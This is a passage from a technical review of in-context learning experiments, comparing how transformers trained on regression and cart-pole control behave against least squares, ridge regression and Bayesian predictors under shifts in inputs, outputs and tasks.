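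Garg and colleagues trained another network on the same inputs but a different prior, in which only 3 of the 20 weights are nonzero. With 10 examples, least squares has an expected error of 0.5 on these tasks. The network's error was 0.09, close to the 0.08 of Lasso, a regression method that favors weight vectors with many zeros. With 5 examples, the errors were 0.75 for least squares, 0.58 for the network and 0.62 for Lasso. Training on weights that are mostly zero therefore let the network predict with little error from 10 examples, which are too few for least squares.

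With a mixed prior, the optimal answer can also be one that no single estimator gives. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) considers training in which half the tasks use all $d$ dimensions and half use only $d/2$. When both kinds of task can explain the context, the optimal weights are an average of two least-squares solutions, one for each kind, weighted by each kind's probability given the context.

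### Missing and weak input directions

Garg and colleagues also tested inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace. Examples from the subspace can't determine all 20 weights, but the queries came from it too, so ten independent examples are enough to predict perfectly. The transformer's error was 0.036 with 10 examples, 0.0014 with 20 and 0.00057 with 40. With 40 examples, it predicted as well as it does on ordinary inputs. *Informativity for Data-driven Prediction* (2026) gives similar conditions for dynamical systems, under which the data determine the prediction without identifying the system.

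This result rules out some alternatives to least squares, such as the averaging rule $X^\top y/k$. Garg and colleagues scaled the inputs to keep their average length unchanged, which doubled the variance in each remaining direction. With 40 examples, the averaging rule would then have an error of about 2.1, roughly twice that of always answering zero.

Earlier exposure during training probably does not explain how the network handles inputs confined to a random subspace. Training began with inputs in 5 dimensions and added one dimension every 2,000 steps, so inputs had missing directions for the first 30,000 of the 500,000 steps. But the missing directions were always the last coordinates, and a network trained without this warm-up behaved much the same in most tests.

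The transformer did worse when some input directions had low variance than when they were missing. In this test, the input variances fell off as $1/i^2$ along randomly chosen axes. The transformer matched least squares up to 10 examples, but then its error leveled off, while the error of least squares reached zero at 20. With 20 or more noiseless examples, the context determines the weights, so missing information can't explain the transformer's remaining error.

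Weak excitation may explain the error on skewed inputs, because their weakest direction has a variance of 0.03, compared with 1 in training. A model that learned the ten strongest directions perfectly and ignored the other ten would have an error of about 0.03. But the strongest direction has a variance of 12.5, far above anything in training, and that could be the cause instead. The test changes both at once, so it can't separate the two explanations. In problems with 30 or more dimensions, the error on skewed inputs also varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random seed, which wouldn't happen if all of them ran least squares.

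Noise in the outputs gives a sharper test, because it makes the error of least squares peak near 20 examples (the expected squared error is infinite at 19, 20 and 21), while ridge regression with the right penalty has no such peak. Garg and colleagues added noise of variance 1 to the outputs at test time, and their transformer's error also peaked near 20 examples. Away from the peak, its error stayed close to that of least squares.

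Here the network shares a weakness of least squares that the data don't require it to have. This is the best evidence in these tests that the theory of an estimator can be used to predict a deep network's failures. But the result doesn't show whether the network follows least squares or the training prior, because it trained only on noiseless outputs, and a Bayesian predictor that expects almost no noise would have the same peak.

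### Balancing a pole after watching it swing

Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?*, training a transformer to control a cart-pole, a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it. The controller has to swing the pole up and balance it using only sideways pushes on the cart. The cart mass $M$, the pole mass $m$ and the pole length $l$ vary between systems, and the network never receives them. Its context is a recording of the system moving without any push on the cart.

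The training data came from an expert controller with access to the three parameters. Each trajectory started with the pole below the horizontal and ran for 50 steps of 0.025 seconds without any force. The expert then pumped energy into the pole and, near the top, switched to a linear-quadratic regulator, which sets the force as a linear function of the state. The transformer had 12 layers and learned to predict the expert's force, the next state and which of the two control modes was active.

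At test time the network receives $N$ unforced observations and the current state, and outputs a force. The simulator applies the force, and the new observation replaces the oldest one in the context. Smith and colleagues tested 100 random systems from each of three sets. Their baseline was the expert controller with its parameters fixed at the training averages, so it does not use the context.

| Test set | Cart mass (kg) | Pole mass (kg) | Pole length (m) | Total mass (kg) | Pole's share of total mass | Success of fixed controller |
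|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 2.0–3.0 | 1.1–2.0 | 1.6–2.1 | 3.1–5.0 | 0.27–0.50 | 78% |
| Easy shift | 1.5–2.0 | 0.3–0.8 | 1.0–1.5 | 1.8–2.8 | 0.13–0.35 | 0% |
| Hard shift | 3.0–3.5 | 2.0–2.5 | 2.2–2.7 | 5.0–6.0 | 0.36–0.45 | 20% |

The transformer's success depended on both context length and training time. After 5,000 training steps, it did not stabilize any system from a single observation, but it improved with longer contexts. After 10,000 steps, it stabilized some systems from a single observation. On the in-distribution and easy sets, success generally rose until the context reached 25 observations. With 50 observations, the 10,000-step network stabilized 86% of the in-distribution systems. It did even better on the easy set at longer contexts. It was also the only version with much success on the hard set, although its success there dropped at the longest context.

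Smith and colleagues argue that one observation can't determine three unknowns, so the later network must have memorized a default behavior. This is plausible because the fixed controller stabilizes 78% of the in-distribution systems without any context. The argument about the training loss also gives us reason to expect a default, because the loss is lowest when the network outputs the average of the expert's forces over all systems that fit the context. But that argument applies to a network that has nearly minimized its loss, and the earlier network apparently had not.

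In distribution, the lead over the fixed controller is 86% to 78%. With 100 systems per test, that is only about one and a half standard errors if the two tests used different systems, so the advantage is uncertain. The lead on the easy set is far too large to be due to chance.

The team also trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, on the same data. With one observation in context, it beat the later transformer on the in-distribution and easy sets. By the time the context reached 50 observations, the transformer had overtaken it on both, but the LSTM stayed ahead on the hard set.

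### What the free motion reveals

Smith and colleagues assume that a long enough context allows one to solve for all the parameters. Their own equations of motion imply that an unforced context never does. The following derivation is not in their paper. Let $\theta$ be the pole's angle from upright, $p$ the cart's position and $\rho = m/(M+m)$ the pole's share of the total mass. Setting the force to zero in their equations gives

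$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g\sin\theta - \rho\, l\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta\cos\theta}{l\left(\tfrac43 - \rho\cos^2\theta\right)}, \qquad \ddot p = \rho\, l\left(\dot\theta^2\sin\theta - \ddot\theta\cos\theta\right)$$

The masses appear only through $\rho$, so a 2 kg cart with a 1.2 kg pole moves exactly like a 2.5 kg cart with a 1.5 kg pole of the same length, however long we watch. Both systems are in the training range.

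The two quantities that do matter are easy to find. The equations can be rearranged to give

$$l = \frac{3\,(g\sin\theta - \ddot p\cos\theta)}{4\,\ddot\theta}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\ddot p}{l\left(\dot\theta^2\sin\theta - \ddot\theta\cos\theta\right)}$$

unless a denominator happens to be zero. Even a context of one observation, together with the current state, shows how both velocities change over one time step. Apart from the small error in reading accelerations from that change, this is enough to determine $l$ and $\rho$. The remaining unknown is the total mass, which 50 unforced observations reveal no better than one.

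A push reveals it immediately. With a force $u$ on the cart,

$$M + m = \frac{u}{\ddot p + \rho\, l\left(\ddot\theta\cos\theta - \dot\theta^2\sin\theta\right)}$$

so one forced step is enough once $l$ and $\rho$ are known. The network gets such a step as soon as its own first force enters the context.

A linearized cart-pole model in *Multitask LQG Control* (2026) has the same structure. Its matrix for free motion contains only the pole length and the ratio of the masses, and the absolute mass enters only through the matrix that multiplies the force. This kind of ambiguity is familiar in robotics, where *A Geometric Characterization of Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017) describes robot links whose mass properties can be identified only in combination with those of the preceding link. Ulusarslan and colleagues likewise give a control input of zero as an example of a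 degenerate experiment.

### What the success rates can confirm

For the first force, the network has to get the total mass from its training prior. In distribution, this causes only a small error. If $\rho = 0.375$, the training ranges allow total masses from 3.2 to 4.8 kg, and a force suited to the average is at most about a quarter too strong. Every system in the shifted sets has a total mass outside the training range, so the prior is wrong for all of them. A network that estimated $l$ and $\rho$ correctly but took the mass from its prior would push too hard on the easy systems, and its first pushes on a typical hard system would be about a quarter too weak.

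Even so, a transformer could do well on all three sets without working out the total mass. In continuous time, a linear-quadratic regulator still balances the linearized system if its forces are too strong by any factor, or too weak by a factor of less than two. During the swing-up, the expert aims for an angular speed given by $\tfrac12 l\,\dot\theta^2 = g(1-\cos\theta)$, which does not depend on mass. The pole length matters much more. A pole of 1.25 m has to swing about 20% faster than one of 1.8 m to reach the top, which may be why the fixed controller, which assumes a length of 1.8 m, stabilized none of the easy systems.

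The published success rates fit this account but can't confirm it, because they don't measure how the network's forces and predictions change after its first push. Smith and colleagues also drew the three parameters independently, so systems with different total masses usually differ in $\rho$ and $l$ as well. A direct test would compare systems with the same $l$, $\rho$ and starting state but different total masses. Their unforced contexts are identical, so the network must choose the same first force for all of them, although the expert would choose different ones. If the network uses the information from its own pushes, its forces should then move toward the expert's, and its predictions of the next state should improve after the first forced step.

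They also can't show that the network learns more about the parameters from a longer recording, because the first step already determines everything that can be learned from free motion. A longer context may help the network compute $l$ and $\rho$ more accurately, and it also lets the network access more of its own forced steps later on.

The drop on the hard systems can't be due to missing information either, since 50 noiseless observations include everything in the first 25. Smith and colleagues suspect that the extra context introduces misleading correlations. Control also starts later after a longer context, when the pole is in a different position, which complicates the comparison.

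Training coverage had a much larger effect than context length. The expert trajectories normally included random disturbances near the top, which gave the network examples of recovering from small errors. Training on trajectories without these disturbances reduced in-distribution success with 50 observations from 86% to 5%. The test contexts were just as informative as before, so identifiability alone would not have predicted this failure.

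Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment on the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. The same ambiguity applies, because multiplying both link masses by a constant leaves the free motion unchanged. After long training, the transformer stabilized up to 74% of the in-distribution systems, compared with 26% for a controller with average parameters. The LSTM did at least as well as the transformer in distribution at every context length above one. On shifted systems with 50 observations, the transformer stabilized 22% (11 systems) and the LSTM 14% (7 systems).

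### Inputs correlated with the noise

Least squares is biased when the noise is correlated with the inputs, as happens when a hidden variable $u$ affects both the input and the output:

$$x = z + u + v, \qquad y = \beta x + u + e$$

where all the variables on the right except $x$ are independent with variance 1. Least squares converges to $\beta + \tfrac13$, because it attributes part of the effect of $u$ to $x$. Two-stage least squares, with $z$ as the instrument, converges to $\beta$.

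Liang and colleagues trained their transformer on problems of this kind with 5 inputs, 10 instruments and 50 examples. The hidden variable affected the examples but not the query, so the best prediction for the query required the true coefficients. For contexts of 20 to 50 examples, the transformer was nearly as accurate as two-stage least squares, and both beat ordinary least squares. The results were similar when they made the hidden variable's influence weaker or up to twice as strong, so the transformer hadn't just learned to subtract a fixed bias.

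The experiment shows that training can produce a method suited to correlated noise. It doesn't test whether a network identified as implementing least squares has the bias that theory predicts, because this network's training didn't favor least squares. Testing that would require giving problems with correlated noise to a network trained on ordinary regression.

The tests with weak or too few instruments add to the evidence on missing information. When the instruments' effect on the inputs fell below about half its usual size, the transformer beat two-stage least squares, whose estimates become erratic with weak instruments. It also did better with only 3 working instruments for 5 coefficients. Liang and colleagues suspect that two-stage least squares isn't quite optimal for their training distribution and that the transformer comes closer. This is plausible because the training coefficients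 were standard Gaussian, and a network that has learned this should not return enormous estimates.

In another test, Liang and colleagues made one input almost exactly twice another, and did the same with two instruments. None of the transformer's training problems had been built to be collinear. The data in this test determine $\beta_4 + 2\beta_5$ but almost nothing else about these two coefficients. Both least-squares methods had errors too large for the plot, while the paper describes the transformer's estimates as consistent. The transformer can't have recovered both coefficients, because under the training prior even the best possible method has an average squared error of about 1 for the pair. We would expect moderate errors from a network that uses its prior for what the data leave undetermined.

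These tests of the instruments and of collinearity vary excitation deliberately, as do Garg and colleagues' tests with a subspace and with perpendicular queries. Most other regression experiments vary it only incidentally, by reporting errors for contexts with fewer examples than dimensions. The tests with skewed inputs vary both excitation and the scale of the strongest directions. Smith and colleagues chose unforced contexts on purpose, but they varied only the length of the recording. They never tested a recording with a few small pushes, which would provide the information needed to determine the one parameter that can't be determined from free motion.

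## Informative contexts with unfamiliar inputs

Most of the contexts in the previous section did not contain enough information to determine the answer. A harder test of the claim that transformers implement least squares uses contexts that do. If the query lies in the span of the context inputs and the outputs have no noise, least squares makes no error, and a transformer that implements it should make almost none. In several such experiments, transformers made large errors.

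### Inputs from outside the training subspace

Hill and colleagues ran the clearest of these experiments. They split the 20-dimensional input space into two random, perpendicular 10-dimensional subspaces, $A$ and $B$, and trained a transformer only on inputs from $A$. The weights could still point in any direction. Otherwise they followed the standard experiment, with 12 layers and 40 noiseless examples per context. They then tested the network on inputs from $A$, from $B$ and from the full space, always drawing the context and the query from the same distribution.

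The network did well on inputs from $A$, but its error was far higher on inputs from $B$ and from the full space. Least squares needs 10 independent examples to predict perfectly in either $A$ or $B$, and 20 in the full space. Training two or three times as long made no appreciable difference. A network trained with noisy outputs also did poorly on $B$.

This result rules out several estimators, by a symmetry argument that isn't in the paper. A context from $B$ is a rotated copy of a context from $A$, with the same distributions of input lengths and angles, outputs, and Gram matrix eigenvalues. Least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent from zero, Newton iteration and the averaging rule all depend on the inputs only through their inner products, so a rotation doesn't change their expected errors, whatever the penalty, step size or number of steps. None of them can succeed on $A$ and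 fail on $B$, so the transformer must treat some directions differently from others, as linear attention does when its preconditioner contains the training covariance.

The simplest estimator of that kind would do least squares on the part of each input that lies in $A$ and ignore the rest. Hill and colleagues tested this possibility with blended inputs

$$x = t\,x_A + (1-t)\,x_B$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the projections of an ordinary Gaussian input onto the two subspaces. The transformer's error rose gradually as $t$ fell from 1 to 0. For least squares on the projected inputs, the contribution of $x_B$ to the outputs acts like noise. With 40 examples and an equal blend, its expected error is about two thirds of the error from always answering zero. Hill and colleagues plotted this estimator's error next to the transformer's, and the two curves differed. So the transformer wasn't simply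 ignoring the unfamiliar directions.

Hill and colleagues also stress a gap that appears without any shift. Once the context determines the answer, the error of least squares falls several orders of magnitude below the transformer's. They take this as clear evidence that transformers don't emulate least squares even on familiar data. This is the weaker of their two arguments, because forecasting failure doesn't require an exact match. The two predictions stay close on familiar inputs, at least by the standards of most applications, but not on inputs from $B$.

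### Whether a Bayesian estimator explains the failure

The transformer might instead implement a Bayesian estimator, which relies on the training prior and can therefore fail on tasks that the prior excludes.

A second experiment in the paper seems to support this. Hill and colleagues left the inputs unrestricted and drew the training weights from $A$. The network then failed on tasks with weights in $B$. They got similar results with training subspaces of 5 and 15 dimensions, and they regard the restrictions on weights and on inputs as leading to the same analysis. For the Bayesian reply, however, the two cases are very different. The comparison that follows is not in their paper. It starts from Bayes' rule:

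$$p(w \mid X, y) \;\propto\; p(w)\; p(y \mid X, w)$$

The distribution of the inputs doesn't appear on the right, because the inputs are independent of the weights.

Suppose that the training weights all lie in $A$. Then $p(w)$ is zero everywhere else, and no context can move the estimate out of $A$. If the true weights lie in $B$, the estimate misses them completely, so the Bayesian account predicts this failure. It also predicts roughly how large the error should be. A Bayesian estimator that allows for a little noise would fit the outputs as well as it could with weights in $A$. When the true weights lie in $B$, this amounts to fitting noise. The expected error, relative to always answering zero, is then

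$$1 + \frac{10}{k-11}$$

for contexts of $k > 11$ examples. This is 1.34 for 40 examples, and the error peaks near 10 examples. Checking for that peak would be a better test of the Bayesian account than checking whether the network fails.

Kwon and colleagues provide some quantitative support. They repeated their rotated-we   ights test on a six-layer GPT-2 model, using 20-dimensional tasks and a 5-dimensional training subspace. With enough examples, the relative error at a rotation of $\theta$ matched the $\sin^2\theta$ of linear attention. The result also fits the Bayesian estimator, whose error would be only 3% higher for their contexts of 150 examples. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise finds that generalization to new tasks does not extend beyond the span of the training subspaces.

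Hill and colleagues also extracted the weight vector implied by their network's behavior. Its component in $A$ had an average length of 0.35, and its component in $B$ had an average length of 0.04. A restricted prior would produce this result, but the paper doesn't specify whether the true weights in these contexts had any component in $B$. If they had none, least squares would also return a vector in $A$.

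If the restriction applied only to the inputs, then the prior covers all 20 dimensions, and Bayes' rule works the same way for inputs in $B$ as for inputs in $A$. Without noise, Bayes' rule gives the least-squares answer, which is perfect after 10 examples. The Bayesian account therefore predicts success, but the transformer failed.

The transformer's errors on blended inputs didn't match those of a Bayesian estimator whose prior gives $w$ no component in $B$. That estimator does least squares on the inputs projected onto $A$. The mismatch counts against a possible defense of the account, that the network learned this narrower prior. The network could have learned it because, when every input lies in $A$, the outputs depend only on the part of $w$ in $A$, so the training sequences would be the same whether or not $w$ had a component in $B$.

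Another defense is to define the Bayesian predictor as any function that minimizes the training loss. Contexts from $B$ have probability zero in training, so this definition is equally compatible with success or failure on them and cannot predict which will occur.

### Excitation in the context and during training

Training coverage explains the failure better. The network has to estimate $w$ from the context, and the optimizer has to find the network's weights during training. Both estimates need inputs that vary in every relevant direction. In the tests on $B$, the context has enough excitation, but the training data had none in those directions. Hill and colleagues also attribute the failure to the training data, though not in terms of excitation.

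The network's first operation shows what goes wrong. It multiplies each input $x$ by a learned matrix $E$ to get a vector of the size that the later layers need. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the training loss $L$ with respect to $Ex$, then for any direction $v$ perpendicular to all the training inputs,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E}\,v \;=\; \sum \delta\,(x\cdot v) \;=\; 0$$

Plain gradient descent therefore never changes $Ev$. The later layers learn to process the vectors that $E$ produces from inputs in $A$, but its encoding of inputs from $B$ is essentially arbitrary. System identification has the same limit when experiments never leave a subspace.

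The actual training differed from this idealization. Hill and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales the update of each entry of $E$ separately. AdamW can therefore change $Ev$, but no error on inputs from $B$ guides the change. The outputs in the context also pass through $E$, along a single coordinate, so the argument covers at least nine of the ten directions in $B$. A warm-up phase set some input coordinates to zero, which may have produced a few inputs outside $A$ early in training.

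By contrast, Garg and colleagues trained their network on inputs from the whole 20-dimensional space. It predicted well when they confined the test inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace. In another test, they fixed the sign of each coordinate across the context inputs, so that these all lay in one orthant (the 20-dimensional version of a quadrant) while the query usually lay in a different one. The network did somewhat worse than with ordinary contexts, but its performance did not collapse. Its error was 0.062 instead of 0.02 with 20 examples, and 0.004 instead of 0.0006 with 40.

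Neither kind of context would ever come up in training by chance, but each input in them would be ordinary there. In the tests on $B$, every input is unlike those in training. Whether training covered the individual inputs seems to matter much more than whether it covered their combination in the context.

A direct test would train a network on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace that changes with every sequence. Each training context would be as narrow as those of Hill and colleagues, but together the contexts would cover all 20 dimensions. If incomplete coverage in training causes the failure, this network should handle inputs from $B$.

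### Larger and smaller inputs

Training can also fail to cover the lengths of the inputs. Hill and colleagues took a network trained on the full space and multiplied all the test inputs, including the query, by factors between 0.5 and 10. They kept the regression weights the same, so the target outputs scaled with the inputs. The errors of least squares and ridge regression barely changed, while the transformer's error grew rapidly as the inputs left the training scale. Part of this growth comes from measuring absolute error, since even a network with constant relative error would have a squared error 100 times larger at a factor of 10 than at a factor of 1.

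Training another network on a mixture of inputs at one, two and three times the original scale substantially reduced the error at unfamiliar scales. The test contexts were as informative as before, so the improvement must come from the training data.

On its own, the scale test is weaker evidence than the subspace test. It counts against least squares, but gradient descent with a fixed step size also fails on rescaled inputs. Garg and colleagues' results help to separate the two. They rescaled either the inputs or the weights, with 40 examples in the context:

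| Factor | Error with rescaled inputs | Error with rescaled weights | Error of always answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.0012 | 0.11 |
| 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.0008 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.0016 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.0278 | 9 |

The last column assumes that the errors are squared errors divided by 20, as in the paper's main results. If so, the network's error was almost three times that of always answering zero when the inputs shrank to a third of their size, but only 6% of that baseline when they tripled. Gradient descent with a fixed step size can't explain the result for small inputs. If it converges at the original scale, it converges more slowly on smaller noiseless inputs, but its average error never exceeds that of answering zero. Ridge regression's average error on such inputs never exceeds that baseline either.

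Rescaling only the query increased the error much less. When Garg and colleagues left the context unchanged, the error hardly rose for queries up to twice as long or up to 16 times shorter, and it grew slowly beyond that range. The robustness to short queries may not mean much, because the correct answer is then close to zero anyway. The robustness to long queries is more impressive, because a typical query, once doubled, is longer than all but about one in 250 million training inputs. Networks can therefore extrapolate somewhat beyond their training coverage in some respects.

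### Larger outputs

Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero are linear in the outputs, so making the outputs ten times larger should raise their squared error exactly 100-fold. The same is true of a Bayesian estimator with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, even when its prior is wrong for the new tasks.

In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on contexts of 20 examples in 5 dimensions. They fixed both the largest singular value and the condition number of the input matrix at 5, so every problem was easy to solve numerically. At test time they used the same kind of inputs but made the true weights ten times larger, which also made the outputs ten times larger. The transformer's squared error increased by a factor of $10^8$, whereas the squared error of an algorithm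 linear in the outputs would have increased by a factor of 100.

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found much the same on an even simpler problem. They trained transformers on polynomials of one variable, with inputs and coefficients between $-1$ and $1$, and then widened the range of the coefficients. For straight lines, widening the range tenfold raised the squared error from 0.000009 to 27, or from 0.002% to 61% of the error from always answering zero. On the same contexts, the error of ridge regression with a polynomial kernel, whose predictions are linear in the outputs, grew by a factor of about 105.

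The transformers' errors grew by such large factors partly because they started out so small. Garg and colleagues' network was initially less precise, and tripling the weights increased its error 46-fold, whereas a linear rule's error would increase 9-fold. That increase is still clearly inconsistent with a linear rule, but an error of 0.03 on outputs three times their usual size would be acceptable for many purposes.

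In a standard transformer, the last step before the readout normalizes the activations, which limits their size. Naim and colleagues prove that this bounds the predictions, whatever the context contains. Such a network therefore can't fit arbitrarily large outputs, and it can't diverge as gradient descent does when the step size is too large. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) had already reported such limits, at about $\pm 13.7$ for a larger model and $\pm 12$ for a smaller one, and conjectured that the network memorizes the largest and smallest values from its training.

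Naim and colleagues trained a network without the final normalization to test whether the limit was hiding a correct estimator. This network was slightly more accurate on familiar data, but its error at the tenfold range was 36, higher than with the normalization. They also multiplied all the outputs in ordinary contexts by a constant. Least squares predictions grew in proportion to the outputs, but the predictions of both networks grew more slowly.

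They also tried to fix this by dividing the outputs in each context by their scale, then multiplying the prediction by that scale. They report that this changed the size of the errors but didn't remove the overall pattern of failure. This is surprising for larger coefficients, because dividing by the scale should make those contexts look much like familiar ones.

Naim and colleagues also suspect that the attention mechanism contributes to the failure. When the query lay up to nine times further out than in training, the first layer's attention concentrated on the equivalent of only 1.8 positions, so most of the context had little influence in that layer. But flattening the attention didn't help, even in networks trained that way from the start, so the concentration may accompany the failure without causing it.

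### Multiplication and precision

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to multiplication, which gradient descent and Newton iteration both need. They prove that a single layer of softmax attention with one head can't compute the square of its input exactly for all inputs. The layer's output is an average of linear functions of the inputs, with positive weights that sum to one, so it can grow at most in proportion to the inputs, while a square grows faster.

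The theorem doesn't cover networks with several layers and feed-forward parts, which can approximate a product closely over a limited range. In practice, these networks still have difficulty multiplying precisely. Two-layer transformers learned to copy entries and apply linear maps with an error of $10^{-8}$, but an eight-layer transformer only reached $10^{-6}$ when multiplying pairs of numbers.

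Even on least squares, adding layers eventually stops improving precision. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 64 layers on problems whose solutions the context fully determined. At first, the error fell faster with each added layer than it does with each step of gradient descent, which fits the earlier evidence for second-order methods. But the error differed little between 32 and 64 layers, and the best was about $10^{-8}$, almost a million times larger than the error gradient descent reached. Someone who had compared only the shallower networks with Newton iteration would have wrongly expected the deeper ones to keep improving.

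An approximate product that works only over the training range would explain why these networks are accurate on familiar data and fail on larger outputs. It can't explain the failure on inputs from $B$, which are no larger than those from $A$ and produce outputs of the same size.

Being able to multiply exactly isn't enough either. Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of three-layer network without softmax to output the gradient of a least-squares problem. One used linear attention and the other gated convolutions, which multiply a filtered copy of the sequence by the sequence itself. Both can represent the gradient exactly. With a training method designed for high precision, both reached an error of about $10^{-13}$, close to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic.

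The team then used each network's output as the gradient in ordinary gradient descent and again made the true weights larger. The gated-convolution network's loss of accuracy was 10,000 times smaller than the standard transformer's. The linear-attention network did about as badly as the transformer, and its iterations diverged once the weights were more than four times their training scale. So even a network that reproduces gradient steps almost to machine precision on its training data may not compute them correctly on other data.

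## Tasks outside the training prior

When the inputs resemble those in training and only the weight vector $w$ changes, least squares should do as well as before, while a Bayesian predictor does well only on tasks that its prior allows for. A transformer can resemble either one, depending on the variety of tasks in its training, so we may expect one network to do well on a new task and another with the same architecture to do poorly.

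### Two optimal predictors

For squared error, the best possible prediction is the posterior mean of $w$ multiplied by the query. Suppose that training draws $w$ from a finite list of $M$ vectors, all equally often, and that the outputs carry Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate is then

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

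Each vector on the list counts according to how well it explains the context. Call this the list predictor.

If training instead draws a new standard Gaussian $w$ for every sequence, the posterior density is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{\|w\|^2}{2} - \frac{\|y - Xw\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The exponent is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is Gaussian and its mean is where the gradient is zero. This gives $(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)\,\hat w = X^\top y$, which is ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2$.

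A one-dimensional example shows how the two differ. Let the list contain only the weights $1$ and $-1$, let $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, and let every context input be 1. With $k$ examples whose noise happens to be zero, the list predictor returns $\tanh(4kw)$ and ridge regression returns $kw/(k+0.25)$:

| True weight | List predictor, 1 example | Ridge, 1 example | List predictor, 16 examples | Ridge, 16 examples |
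|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (on the list) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 (new) | 0.66 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 3 (new) | 1.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 | 2.95 |

The two predictors give almost the same predictions on the old task after 16 examples. On the new task, where the weight is 0.2, the list predictor gets worse with more examples because it assigns more probability to a weight of 1 and less to $-1$.

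### How many training tasks are enough

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) compared transformers with the list predictor and ridge regression. They trained an eight-layer network on eight-dimensional regression with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and up to 16 examples, and varied the number of tasks on the list. With up to about 64 tasks, the network's errors matched the list predictor's, so it did very well on old tasks and badly on new ones. As the list grew, both the network and the list predictor moved toward ridge regression, but the network did so with far fewer tasks.

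This is surprising because the list predictor has the lowest possible training loss. To test whether the network hadn't trained for long enough to learn the list, the team increased the number of sequences per task. The extra training made the network more like the list predictor below about 16,000 tasks ($2^{14}$), but more like ridge regression above about 33,000 ($2^{15}$). Replacing each listed task with a small Gaussian centered on it improves the list predictor on new tasks, but the network still beat it, even with the best Gaussian width.

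The threshold varies between models, so it cannot be looked up for a new one. It roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) lowered it. A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Below the threshold, the small networks changed algorithm during training, first approaching ridge regression and then moving away from it. The algorithm identified at one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for a later one.

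*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) later derived when each kind of solution appears in a different setting, where documents are drawn from a finite set of topics. The general solution estimates token frequencies from the document itself and is available early. The specialized one appears only after the training tokens outnumber the parameters that define the topics. Both predicted scales matched the behavior of trained transformers with no fitted parameters. But counting parameters can't fully explain when networks specialize in regression. A list of $2^{15}$ tasks in eight dimensions contains about 262,000 numbers, yet the network of Raventós and colleagues saw about two billion outputs without specializing.

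More training tasks can even do harm. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived the error of a linear-attention layer whose training and test tasks have different covariances. The part of the error that depends on the directions of the test tasks is

$$\frac1d \operatorname{tr}(C_{\text{test}}\,K)$$

where $C_{\text{test}}$ is the covariance of the test tasks and $K$ depends on the training setup and on the overall size of the test tasks. Roughly speaking, test tasks are expensive if they point in directions where the training tasks were weak. When the two sets of tasks are well aligned, adding distinct training tasks lowers the error. When they are badly aligned, it can raise the error. Letey and colleagues found that this measure also predicts the performance of nonlinear transformers.

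### Training on part of the sphere

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) drew training tasks, which were ten-dimensional weight vectors of length 1, from a spherical cap containing all unit vectors within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction $v$. They trained networks on caps with $\phi$ from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere), with 50 examples per context, and tested them on tasks from narrow bands of the sphere, all the way to the opposite pole, $-v$.

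Without noise, networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, even at the opposite pole, which is 60° from the nearest training task in a 120° cap. With output noise of variance 0.25, the threshold was about 135°.

The threshold stayed near 120° for networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers. It also barely changed with the dimension of the problem, even though a 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and 94% in ten, so the share of the sphere that training covers can't be what sets the threshold. The number of tasks also matters. In a grid of 480 networks trained on 4 to 2,048 distinct tasks, those that generalized to the opposite pole were trained with both a wide cap and many tasks.

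Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions for nonlinear problems. The threshold was about 135° in a classification task where the output shows only which side of a plane the input lies on. It was also about 135° when the task was a small neural network with 12 weights and each layer's weights came from a separate sphere. When all 12 weights came from one sphere, the threshold was about 60°, although that estimate is based on test angles below 90°.

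Neither least squares nor a Bayesian predictor with the cap as its prior gives a threshold at 120°. Least squares recovers any $w$ from ten noiseless examples, regardless of the cap. The Bayesian predictor fails on tasks outside any cap smaller than the full sphere. If it allowed for a little noise, then for a 120° cap and a task near the opposite pole, its estimate would be close to the nearest vector in the cap, and its error would be about 90% of the error from always predicting zero.

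An argument that is not in the paper shows that the networks trained on caps of 90° and 105° do not implement least squares, ridge regression or gradient descent from zero. These estimators are linear in the outputs, so their average error is the same for $w$ and $-w$. Once the cap reaches 90°, every task outside it is the negative of a task inside it. A network that implemented one of these estimators and predicted well inside the cap would therefore also predict well outside it, but these networks did clearly worse outside.

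The results on familiar tasks also included a warning sign. On short contexts, networks trained on small caps beat least squares, which is possible only if they use information about where the training tasks lie. Networks trained on wide caps performed much like least squares, except that their error didn't drop to zero at ten examples.

### Why a subspace is worse than a cap

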